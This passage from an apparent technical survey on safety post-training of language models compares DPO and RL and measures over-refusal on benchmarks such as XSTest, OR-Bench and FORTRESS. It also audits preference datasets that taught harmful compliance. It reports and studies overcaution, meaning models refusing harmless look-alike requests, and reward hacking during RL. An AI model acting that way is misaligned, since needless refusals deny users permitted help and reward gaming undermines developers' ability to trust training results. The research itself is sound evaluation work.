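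The merging stage used on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and the specialists guide it token by token. Reflection AI saw the same swing towards refusal and back in several training iterations, but didn't isolate the cause. The mixture of harmful and harmless tasks could explain why refusals of harmless requests rose during RL, and the other specialist, which had no dedicated safety training, could explain why they fell again. A developer who evaluated only the safety specialist would have seen a much more restrictive model than the one users received.

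Model size also had a large effect. In an earlier iteration, Reflection AI enlarged the safety specialist from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7%, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. Some over-refusal may therefore occur because the model can't tell similar requests apart, a problem that better pairs would only partly correct.

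### Choosing between DPO and RL

DPO needs much less computation than reinforcement learning. It uses only the model and a frozen copy, and it trains on stored responses. Safe RLHF needs those two plus a reward model, a cost model and a critic. Group-relative methods do not use a critic but generate many more responses. In each step of its RL with GenRM, NVIDIA generated 2,048 responses and had a 235-billion-parameter model make 2,048 comparisons. Its DPO experiment took 50 steps on stored pairs.

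Neither DPO nor RL is reliably stable. DPO can lower the probability of good refusals along with bad answers, and its preference pairs become outdated as the model changes. RL uses responses from the current model, but as training continues, the model can learn to exploit errors in the reward. The developer may notice only after an expensive run, as Mu and colleagues did. Results also vary enough near the end of RL that Mu and colleagues averaged five checkpoints for every score.

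There is little direct evidence that RL produces safer models than DPO. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Safe RLHF was only slightly safer than ordinary DPO trained on harmlessness labels and refused slightly fewer harmless requests, though it is a far more complicated procedure. OpenAI and Qwen report more impressive results, but they compare one RL reward with another, so their results don't show whether DPO could have done as well.

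For a small team with clearly labelled pairs from its own model, DPO is the sensible first choice. RL becomes more attractive when the best answer is partial help, when harm depends on a long conversation or a series of actions, or when the developer already runs RL for other skills and can add safety tasks with little extra work. RL also requires a trustworthy judge. Before starting RL, Mu and colleagues measured how often their reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one. A developer can run the same test on stored triplets held out from training, and should report results for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes separately, because a judge that favours every refusal will do well on the harmful requests and fail on the look-alikes.

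## Over-refusal: how it arises, how to measure it and what reduces it

If every training prompt about private messages is harmful and has a refusal as its chosen response, "refuse anything about private messages" fits the data as well as "refuse to help people spy on others". A model that learns the broader rule will refuse to help a user move their own old messages to a new phone. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the request. For example, one version of Llama 2 refused to help a user beat a partner at checkers.

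Refusal spreads because training on one prompt also changes the model's responses to others. When a small training step makes a refusal of prompt x more likely, the log-probability of the same refusal after another prompt x′ changes by approximately

η × g(x′) · g(x)

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that refusal more likely. The more closely the two prompts' gradients align, the more the refusal carries over from one to the other. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks a related measure during the safety training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. It compares 25 harmful prompts with 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary instructions. Carry-over between harmful prompts and look-alikes was particularly high throughout training. Training the model to refuse a harmful prompt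 therefore tends to make it more likely to refuse the look-alikes too, unless other training examples counteract this.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looks for the wording that causes over-refusal. It uses GPT-4o to remove the explicitly harmful words from a training prompt and keeps the rest as a "refusal trigger". For example, "How do I secretly read my partner's messages?" might become "How do I read messages?" In the tested model's hidden states, harmless requests that the model refused lay closer to these triggers than harmless requests it answered. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that models learn to refuse the harmless wording in harmful prompts.

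### How much safety data is too much

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how the number of safety examples affects a model's behavior by fine-tuning early open models on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals. Without the safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2–5% of the total, made its answers substantially less harmful.

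With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the training data, the model gave exaggerated safety responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Accuracy on a reading test was 77.2% without safety data and 77.1% with the largest amount, and a test of general instructions showed no decline. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. With enough of these prompts, a model might be able to train on a larger share of safety examples without this problem, so 9% is not a general limit.

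The same imbalance affected their scoring model. They had trained it to rate harmfulness using only conversations in which people tried to provoke harm, and it rated ordinary helpful answers as harmful. Adding 2,000 helpful examples with a harm score of zero corrected this.

### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest:

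| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 harmless requests | 495 | 9,405 |

About 84% of the model's refusals are wrong. It would have to refuse fewer than 1% of harmless requests for at least half of its refusals to be right.

Over-refusal tests consist of look-alikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a score of 5% doesn't mean that the model refuses 5% of all harmless requests. If 300 of 9,900 harmless requests are look-alikes and the model refuses 5% of those and none of the others, it makes 15 wrong refusals, compared with 495 if it refused 5% of all 9,900. To estimate the harm to users, a developer needs both the test score and the share of look-alikes in real traffic.

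Wrong refusals do more harm when a model works through a task in steps. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that one refusal can stop an entire protein-design pipeline. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, about 40% of harmless runs would fail.

### XSTest

XSTest has 250 harmless questions in ten groups. Some use a word with two meanings, some set violence in a video game, and others ask for a definition or a historical fact. Another 200 questions are minimally edited versions that are harmful, so "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) becomes "kill a person". The harmful questions help identify models that pass the harmless ones by answering everything.

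Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand. A full refusal includes a response that offers only an alternative. A partial refusal mixes refusing and answering, for example by calling it unsafe to kill time at an airport and then suggesting ways to do so. Two annotators agreed on 94–98% of the labels, depending on the model. The first results were:

| Model, 2023 | Full refusal of harmless prompts | Partial refusal |
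|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Mistral's low score was not a good result, because without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) it also complied with the most unsafe prompts.

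Most later users of XSTest label responses with a program instead of by hand, which can change the result. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* scored Gemma models both by matching stock refusal phrases and with Llama Guard 3. Measured over-refusal was usually lower with Llama Guard 3, because it labels needless refusals as safe. Phrase matching can overestimate over-refusal by counting apologies for not understanding the question as refusals.

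XSTest has become easy for newer models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused 4.22% of safe prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B only 0.44%. However, XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so the refusal rate from a single run must be a multiple of 0.4%, and neither figure is. The figures match 19 and 2 refusals out of all 450 prompts, safe and unsafe, so the true rates on the safe prompts may be 7.6% and 0.8%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* extends the test to 580 prompts of twelve types and marks the words in each that may cause a refusal.

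### OR-Bench

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, generated look-alikes automatically:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. It rewrote each one into five prompts meant to be harmless but likely to provoke a refusal.
3. Three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they rejected it, a model without safety training answered it, and the prompt could still enter the test if they judged the answer safe.

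The full OR-Bench set contains 80,000 prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, and 600 harmful prompts serve as a check. Keyword matching detects refusals on the full set, while GPT-4 labels responses to the hard and harmful sets. The two methods differed by only 1–2% in the samples that Cui and colleagues report.

Refusal rates on the hard subset in 2024 ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the way they selected prompts for this subset inflates the rates. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of prompts.

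Many of OR-Bench's hard prompts may not be harmless. *DDOR* (2026) compares OR-Bench's labels with human ones on 150 hard prompts, which OR-Bench labels safe, and 150 prompts it labels harmful. Of the prompts that people considered harmful, OR-Bench had labelled 28.28% safe. Together with the other error rates in the comparison, this implies that people considered 56 of the 150 hard prompts (37%) harmful. A model that refused only those 56 hard prompts would match the human labels on all 150 but have an over-refusal score of 37%.

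Cui and colleagues estimated that only about 1.8% of the prompts that passed their filter were harmful. Both figures could be right, because selecting prompts that several models refuse also raises the share of harmful prompts that the filter missed. The hard subset can still help compare two versions of a model, but a developer should not try to bring the refusal rate on it to zero.

### FORTRESS

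*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests models with requests related to weapons, political violence and crime. Experts wrote 500 dangerous prompts, most of them disguised, and a harmless look-alike for each. For example, one dangerous prompt asks for a famous robbery retold with modern technology, including how the thieves disable the security systems, while its harmless counterpart asks only what happened in the robbery.

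The two halves use different scoring methods. Each dangerous prompt has four to seven yes/no questions about whether the response contains particular harmful details. Three judges answer each question, and the majority answer counts. A response with two "yes" answers out of five scores 40. The risk score is the average over all prompts, so a score of 15 doesn't mean that 15% of responses were harmful. For the harmless half, GPT-4o-mini judges whether each response is a refusal, and it agrees with human labels 95.5% of the time.

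Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds unpublished prompts to the original ones, includes these results. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 13.4 | Not listed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 14.2 | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 15.6 | Not listed |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 18.7 | Not listed |
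| Claude 4 Opus with thinking | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has a risk score as low as the newest models' scores, but it refused one in five harmless prompts. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the newest models refuse harmless prompts at a similar rate.

Its treatment of outside filters makes this gap more serious. When a provider's filter blocks a prompt, the risk counts as zero if the prompt is dangerous, and the block doesn't count as a refusal if the prompt is harmless. A service whose filter blocked everything would therefore get perfect scores for both risk and refusals.

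The harmless look-alikes are also plainer than the dangerous prompts. Few of them seem to use an elaborate role-play or story, so a model could do well on both halves by refusing every prompt that does. WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts would show whether a model does this.

### Reporting both error rates

A useless model can score better than a useful one on either error rate alone or on overall accuracy. The model in the earlier example handled 95% of the 10,000 requests correctly, but a model that never refused would have handled 99% correctly.

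Weidener and colleagues combine the two rates in Youden's J, the refusal rate on risky prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. The earlier model has a J of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while a model that refuses everything or nothing has a J of zero. Their test has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set differ only in the protein, which makes them harmless, borderline or dual-use (useful for both research and harm). Across 19 models in May 2026, overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate.

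J should be reported alongside the two rates, not instead of them, because it treats a one-point increase in either error as equally bad. It also depends on which prompts are classed as risky. One of the dual-use prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote, yet refusing that prompt raises J.

Measurements of over-refusal are more reliable than those of harmful compliance. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, two judges' scores correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline responses. A small difference in harmful compliance between two models may therefore reflect the choice of judge.

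### Scale AI's experiments with Nemotron 3.5

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports both kinds of error before and after safety training. Scale AI sells this kind of training data. Its Red Team also co-wrote the FORTRESS paper and built the SFT data, so the training prompts may resemble the test prompts more than another developer's would.

The first experiment trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. SFT used dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. Scale AI then added synthetic tasks and reasoning examples, followed by DPO. These are the FORTRESS results with thinking on, meaning that the model reasons before it answers:

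| Stage | Risk score | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 20.8 | No added refusals |
| After the later stages | 15.3 | 12.5% |

SFT lowered the risk score by 5.0 points without additional refusals. The later stages lowered it by another 5.5 points but raised over-refusal by 4.5 percentage points, or about 22 of the 500 harmless prompts. Scale AI doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of the synthetic examples, so either could be the cause. Its account of this training also leaves out whether the DPO pairs included over-refusals as rejected responses.

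Scale AI describes the final risk score as ahead of many leading models. The score is close to those of GPT 6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But among the models with a listed over-refusal score, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused more than 12.5% of the harmless prompts. With thinking off, training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, but the trained model without thinking was still riskier than the untrained model with thinking. Accuracy on difficult science questions did not drop.

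For the second experiment, Scale AI wrote 260 requests that involve profiling, such as ranking job candidates and flagging those who are probably foreign-born. Each request has a lawful version that leaves out the profiling. Scale AI trained a different model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, with RL. Bolt's refusal rate on profiling requests rose from 8% to 59%, while it completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both before and after training. It refused 54% of profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, which were absent from the training data.

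Training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. Instruction-following scores stayed the same within the margin of error, though refusals rose slightly on one over-refusal benchmark. Bolt improved greatly from a low starting point, but it still complied with 41% of the profiling requests. The task may also be easier than FORTRESS, because the harmful part is an explicit instruction that the twin lacks. In FORTRESS, the model often has to infer the harm from a disguised request.

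### Remedies that change the data

The most direct remedy is to use over-refusals as rejected responses, as NVIDIA did in its pairs for Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA reports no run without them, so the best evidence comes from Mu and colleagues, whose model stopped refusing every harmless request after they added such refusals to the data. This is a before-and-after comparison from one developer, but the change was very large.

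Both the mechanism of over-refusal and a partly controlled experiment support pairing harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes. In the experiment, Wu and colleagues' vision-language model balanced safety and over-refusal better with contrasting images than with random crops of the original. A single triplet can combine the two remedies, as in the example about the user's own phone. The refusal triggers suggest that developers can find harmless look-alikes by removing the harmful part of a training prompt and completing the remainder as an ordinary request.

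The chosen responses to harmful prompts matter too. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model from several small add-on modules and a router that decides which to use. They trained the modules on harmful answers and the router on 800 safe, informative ones. In a control run, they replaced the harmful answers with a fixed apology but kept the 800 informative examples, and the model refused almost everything. The tests used harmful topics, so they don't measure over-refusal, but they show that a small set of good answers may not outweigh a larger set of identical refusals. Informative answers also take work to obtain, because GPT-4 gave a blanket refusal about 75% of the time even when the researchers asked for an informative response, so they had to keep sampling.

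Changing the mixing ratio has less predictable effects. Bianchi and colleagues' results show that the amount of safety data affects over-refusal, but Menezes and colleagues found no consistent relationship between over-refusal and the share of general data. More general data can also weaken safety. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on an even mix of helpfulness and safety pairs as a baseline. The average success rate of harmful requests rose from 3.8% to 15.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 4.6% to 8.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, but fell slightly for two other models. Over-refusal also increased during Beam's RL training, which used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, but Reflection AI did not test another ratio.

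### Larger models

A larger model may distinguish similar requests better. When Reflection AI enlarged its safety specialist fivefold with the same data, over-refusal fell by almost half, though refusals of harmful requests also fell slightly. Cui and colleagues' results on their hard subset are less consistent:

| Family | Over-refusal, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 87.4%, 91.0%, 96.0% |
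| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 69.3%, 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B, 405B) | 31.0%, 3.0%, 6.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B, 32B, 72B) | 39.2%, 50.7%, 46.9% |

In Llama 2, the largest model refused most often. Size probably helps only if the training data distinguish harmful prompts from harmless sensitive ones. If every sensitive prompt in the data is paired with a refusal, a larger model may learn more thoroughly to refuse them all.

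### On-policy distillation and correction after training

SafeSteer tries to add safety without disturbing the rest of the model:

1. It compares the model's hidden states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a "refusal direction". Adding this direction at one layer turns a copy of the model into a teacher that refuses everything.
2. The teacher refuses harmless instructions, and a voting procedure selects the 50 tokens that the added direction makes more likely most often.
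3. The student, the original model, writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful prompts.
4. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

The loss at one position is

Σ p_student(v) × ln(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v))

where v runs over the 50 selected tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. This is a form of on-policy distillation, the method that Reflection AI used to merge Beam's specialists.

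With SafeSteer, average attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, while the model's average score on five capability tests stayed at about 69%. For Llama 3 8B, attack success barely changed (3.8% to 3.5%). SafeSteer is promising for limiting the loss of general ability, but these results are not evidence that it reduces over-refusal, because none of the seven safety tests or five capability tests measures it. A model can stay good at mathematics and coding and still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. There is a clear risk that this training increases such refusals, since its prompts are all harmful and its teacher also refuses harmless requests.

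*RISA* leaves the model unchanged and checks its first response. Fixed rules handle prompts with a clear pattern. For the rest, a linear classifier reads the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt and estimates whether the model should refuse. The system intervenes only when strong evidence contradicts the first response:

| First response | Prompt looks harmless | Prompt looks harmful | Unclear |
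|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Keep | Replace with a refusal | Keep |
| Refusal | Generate a new answer | Keep | Keep |

Methods that adjust every response can turn a good answer into a refusal. In one of RISA's examples, such a method made a model refuse to explain how to blow up a balloon, although its first answer had been fine. Checking whether a response needs adjusting before changing it avoids this problem.

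RISA corrects harmful answers more reliably than over-refusals. Replacing a harmful answer with a fixed refusal always works once the system detects the error. Correcting an over-refusal requires a new answer from the same model that just refused, and the model may refuse again. RISA is therefore useful when a policy changes too often for retraining, but it is a weaker remedy for over-refusal than better training pairs.

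### Is some over-refusal an acceptable price?

In areas such as biological weapons, a developer could reasonably accept many needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer. Suppose a more cautious version of the model in the earlier example refuses 99% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. It gives one harmful answer instead of five but makes 1,980 wrong refusals instead of 495, which is about 371 extra wrong refusals for each harmful answer prevented (1,485 / 4). That trade seems absurd for rude jokes but reasonable for instructions that could help cause a pandemic. The argument for caution is stronger when the model is more capable, and Weidener and colleagues cite a test on which o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities.

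The argument holds only if the refusals prevent harm. Knight and colleagues calculated a risk score of 89.0 for an attacker who can choose the most compliant of 26 models for each prompt, compared with 14.1 for the safest single model. One developer's caution may therefore only lead the attacker to use another model. Refusals can also obstruct work on vaccines, detection or other protection. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether cautious filters mainly prevent misuse or impede legitimate research.

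Extra caution doesn't always improve detection. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless prompts that resemble them. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models. A system prompt asking for safe and helpful behaviour also increased both rates, but by very different amounts in different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% and 10% more.

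If a model becomes more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it will refuse more of both. Better training can improve its ability to tell them apart. On FORTRESS, Claude 4 Opus with thinking had a lower risk score than Claude 3.5 Haiku and about one-seventh of its over-refusal. RefusalBench provides a stronger example, from biology. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused all 75 attempts at 15 openly harmful requests, but their overall results imply that Kimi refused more than 80% of the harmless research prompts and Grok at most about 21%. A model can therefore refuse those 15 requests without refusing as many harmless ones as Kimi did, though the two models might perform differently on disguised harmful requests.

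Some of the trade-off would remain even with perfect training data. Two people can send the same question about a pathogen, one to protect a laboratory and the other to cause harm, and the model has no basis for treating them differently. Refusing fails the first person, and a full answer may help the second cause harm. Partial help, which safe-completions training rewards, can reduce both problems if the useful part of the answer can be separated from the dangerous part.

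## Auditing the dataset for pairs that teach the wrong lesson

Preference training on widely used open datasets has made models more willing to answer some harmful requests. Many pairs in these datasets have the compliant response labeled as chosen and the refusal as rejected, which is the wrong way round for safety. Developers built the datasets to improve models in general, so a model can get better at mathematics and writing while it starts answering some harmful requests it used to refuse.

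The most closely traced case is OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter model from just before and just after DPO. Both refused plain harmful requests. When the request also contained an instruction about how to write the answer, such as a word limit, the earlier checkpoint still refused but the later one often complied. On one such prompt, the later checkpoint complied 95% of the time when the word limit was included and 0% of the time when it was not. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

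Xiao and Aranguri measured this change by sampling 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from a collection of real conversations. A safety test made up of plain harmful requests would have missed it.

The way Ai2 labelled the pairs helps explain the errors. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The top answer became the chosen response, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected response. If a rubric gives more weight to following instructions than to safety, an answer that complies with the request and keeps to the word limit will score higher than a refusal. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes the same problem in UltraFeedback, another popular preference dataset. UltraFeedback's raw scores cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but not safety, and a common version of the dataset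 reduces them to one chosen/rejected label.

### Tracing the change to individual pairs

Xiao and Aranguri looked for training pairs whose two responses differ in the same way as the model's answers before and after DPO:

1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests. The researchers kept the 150 for which only the DPO checkpoint gave harmful answers, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction.
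2. For each of the 150, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint and averaged its hidden states over each answer. They then subtracted the SFT answer's average from the DPO answer's.
3. The mean of these 150 differences gave them a single direction, called a probe.
4. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's average hidden state from the chosen response's.
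5. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity with the probe, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

They also added the probe to the SFT checkpoint's hidden states while it generated responses. This made the model comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly affected its answers to the same requests without one. The probe therefore seems to capture this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

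The top-ranked pairs, with similarities of up to 0.59, mostly contained sexual or demeaning requests with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen response complied and the rejected one refused, so these pairs taught harmful compliance. In the lowest-ranked pairs, with similarities down to −0.63, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. Some of these pairs were also mislabelled and taught needless refusal. In one, the chosen response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

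### Filtering, swapping and dropping source models

High similarity doesn't prove that a pair caused the behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs and reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly lower |
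| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change |

These are relative reductions, so if the model had given harmful answers half the time, the three changes would have brought the rate down to about 19%, 11% and 8%.

Filtering did not noticeably affect instruction-following. According to the article's main text, it did not worsen over-refusal on XSTest either, but the appendix shows a slight increase after both filtering and swapping, so developers should expect over-refusal to rise slightly.

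Swapping probably works better than filtering because, as in SafeDPO, it turns bad examples into good ones. But it also makes the previously rejected refusal the new target, and that refusal may be curt, preachy or unnecessary. In one of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers' policies would allow. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) reports DPO runs on part of the data for a later model, Olmo 3, with the original labels and with all of them reversed. Training on the reversed labels changed the model more, mainly towards refusal. Swapping too many labels could therefore replace harmful compliance with over-refusal.

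Dropping source models removes much more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would contain a response from at least one of the four dropped models, compared with the 8% that the probe flagged. To choose the four, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's chosen responses fell among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They tried four ranking methods, and each produced a different set of models. A variant of the probe produced the most effective set. The 84% is therefore probably the best of several attempts, and another developer might do less well.

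Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient-based method, which estimates each pair's influence from how it would change the model's parameters, cost about $320. Having GPT-5-mini score every response for toxicity cost $500. The probe also reduced the behaviour most when 30,000 pairs were changed, though the other two methods reduced it more when the fewest pairs were removed.

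The $30 leaves out the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers sampled 200 answers to each of the 8,000 requests from each checkpoint, 100 with the formatting instruction and 100 without it. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, which would cost about $2,100 at the judge's price per response. A smaller search might have been enough, but a developer who wants to check for only one behaviour may find it cheaper to use a judge. Unlike a judge, the probe also requires a trained DPO model and can be built only after the behaviour has appeared.

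### Predicting what DPO will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to find such problems before training. They studied Dolci, the preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusing or quoting scripture. The method has five steps:

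1. Run the chosen and rejected responses through the model and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group represents a broader concept.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts in their responses, ignoring which response is chosen.
4. In each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Subtract the same difference for all the other pairs.
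5. Keep the results that point the same way in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size.

Suppose refusal features appear in 20% of chosen responses and 60% of rejected ones among pairs about illegal drugs, a difference of −40 points. If the difference is zero elsewhere, the score is −40, and the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse less often on that topic. The subtraction in step 4 matters because chosen responses are often longer, which makes many features more common in them regardless of topic.

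The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci with DPO and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method starts from the kind of prompt instead of the kind of response. It can separate refusals of unsafe prompts from refusals of harmless requests for advice, so it could also help find pairs that teach over-refusal. But its R² was only 0.58, perhaps because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

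Both figures come from prompts in Dolci itself. They show that the method can predict how a model's answers to such prompts will shift, but not how often the model will comply with a new kind of attack.

The method flagged many pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, often requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals. Bhalla and colleagues confirmed the effect in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. After DPO, the models complied with more harmful requests than after SFT and refused fewer harmless ones, so DPO had made them more willing to answer in general. A developer who tracked only over-refusal would have mistaken this for progress. Likelihood displacement can also make refusals rarer, so a fall in refusals alone doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

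Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the research to customers, the company is building the techniques into Silico, the platform it sells to model developers. However, other evidence supports the central finding. Ai2 (2026), which built Dolci, attributes part of the loss of safety to pairs in which the preferred response complies. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, also found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO from the data alone, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Most of the change came from the model refusing less, so their method may have detected little more than that.

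### Changing the lesson during training

Bhalla and colleagues tested four ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted concept:

| Method | What changes during training | Result for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The developer removes examples that teach the concept | Can block the lesson but not teach the opposite |
| Reward shaping | The loss includes a score for the concept | The most consistent improvement across models |
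| Activation steering | The developer adds the concept to the model's hidden states, so that the model has less reason to learn it | Weaker, and sensitive to how it is set up |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model links it to the prompt | No consistent improvement |

Reward shaping replaces the score r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the strength of the correction. Carried through the derivation of DPO, this gives

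loss = −ln σ(margin + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

where s⁺ belongs to the chosen response and s⁻ to the rejected one. Suppose the concept is harmful compliance, with s = 1 for a response that complies and s = 0 for one that refuses, and λ is 2. At the start of training the margin is zero, so without the correction every pair has a gradient weight of 0.50. For a mislabelled pair, the correction adds 2 to the margin and the weight falls to 0.12. For a correctly labelled pair, it subtracts 2 and the weight rises to 0.88. Reward shaping thus weakens the bad pairs and strengthens the good ones, much as the offset in SafeDPO strengthens pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. A larger λ can therefore teach more refusal than the labels alone would.

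Activation steering sometimes backfired. When the researchers added a refusal direction while training the model on chosen responses, the direction later had less effect on the model's behaviour. Adding it during training on rejected responses worked better, but not as well as reward shaping.

None of the methods reliably fixed narrower problems. DPO on Dolci also taught Llama 3.1 8B to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from and invent links to support resources. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The researchers used text patterns to find and remove fan fiction pairs, but DPO on the remaining data still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They found many more such examples in the SFT data, and other DPO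 pairs that reward fiction may have strengthened what the model had already learned from those examples.

### When filtering disappoints

Two posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, report similar failures with SFT data. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and chose seven behaviours that appeared or grew during training. They ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each behaviour, using a judge, a probe, activation differences and a gradient method. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

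For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples told users that their feelings are valid, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say this less often. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant character, which almost any SFT data can bring out.

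Refusal was the exception. The model refused less when the researchers removed the examples that contributed most to refusal, and training on coding problems alone did not teach it to refuse. When they added the top quarter of refusal examples to the coding data, the model refused again.

To check that their ranking methods worked at all, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then removed 6,000 examples:

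| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradient method | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0% |

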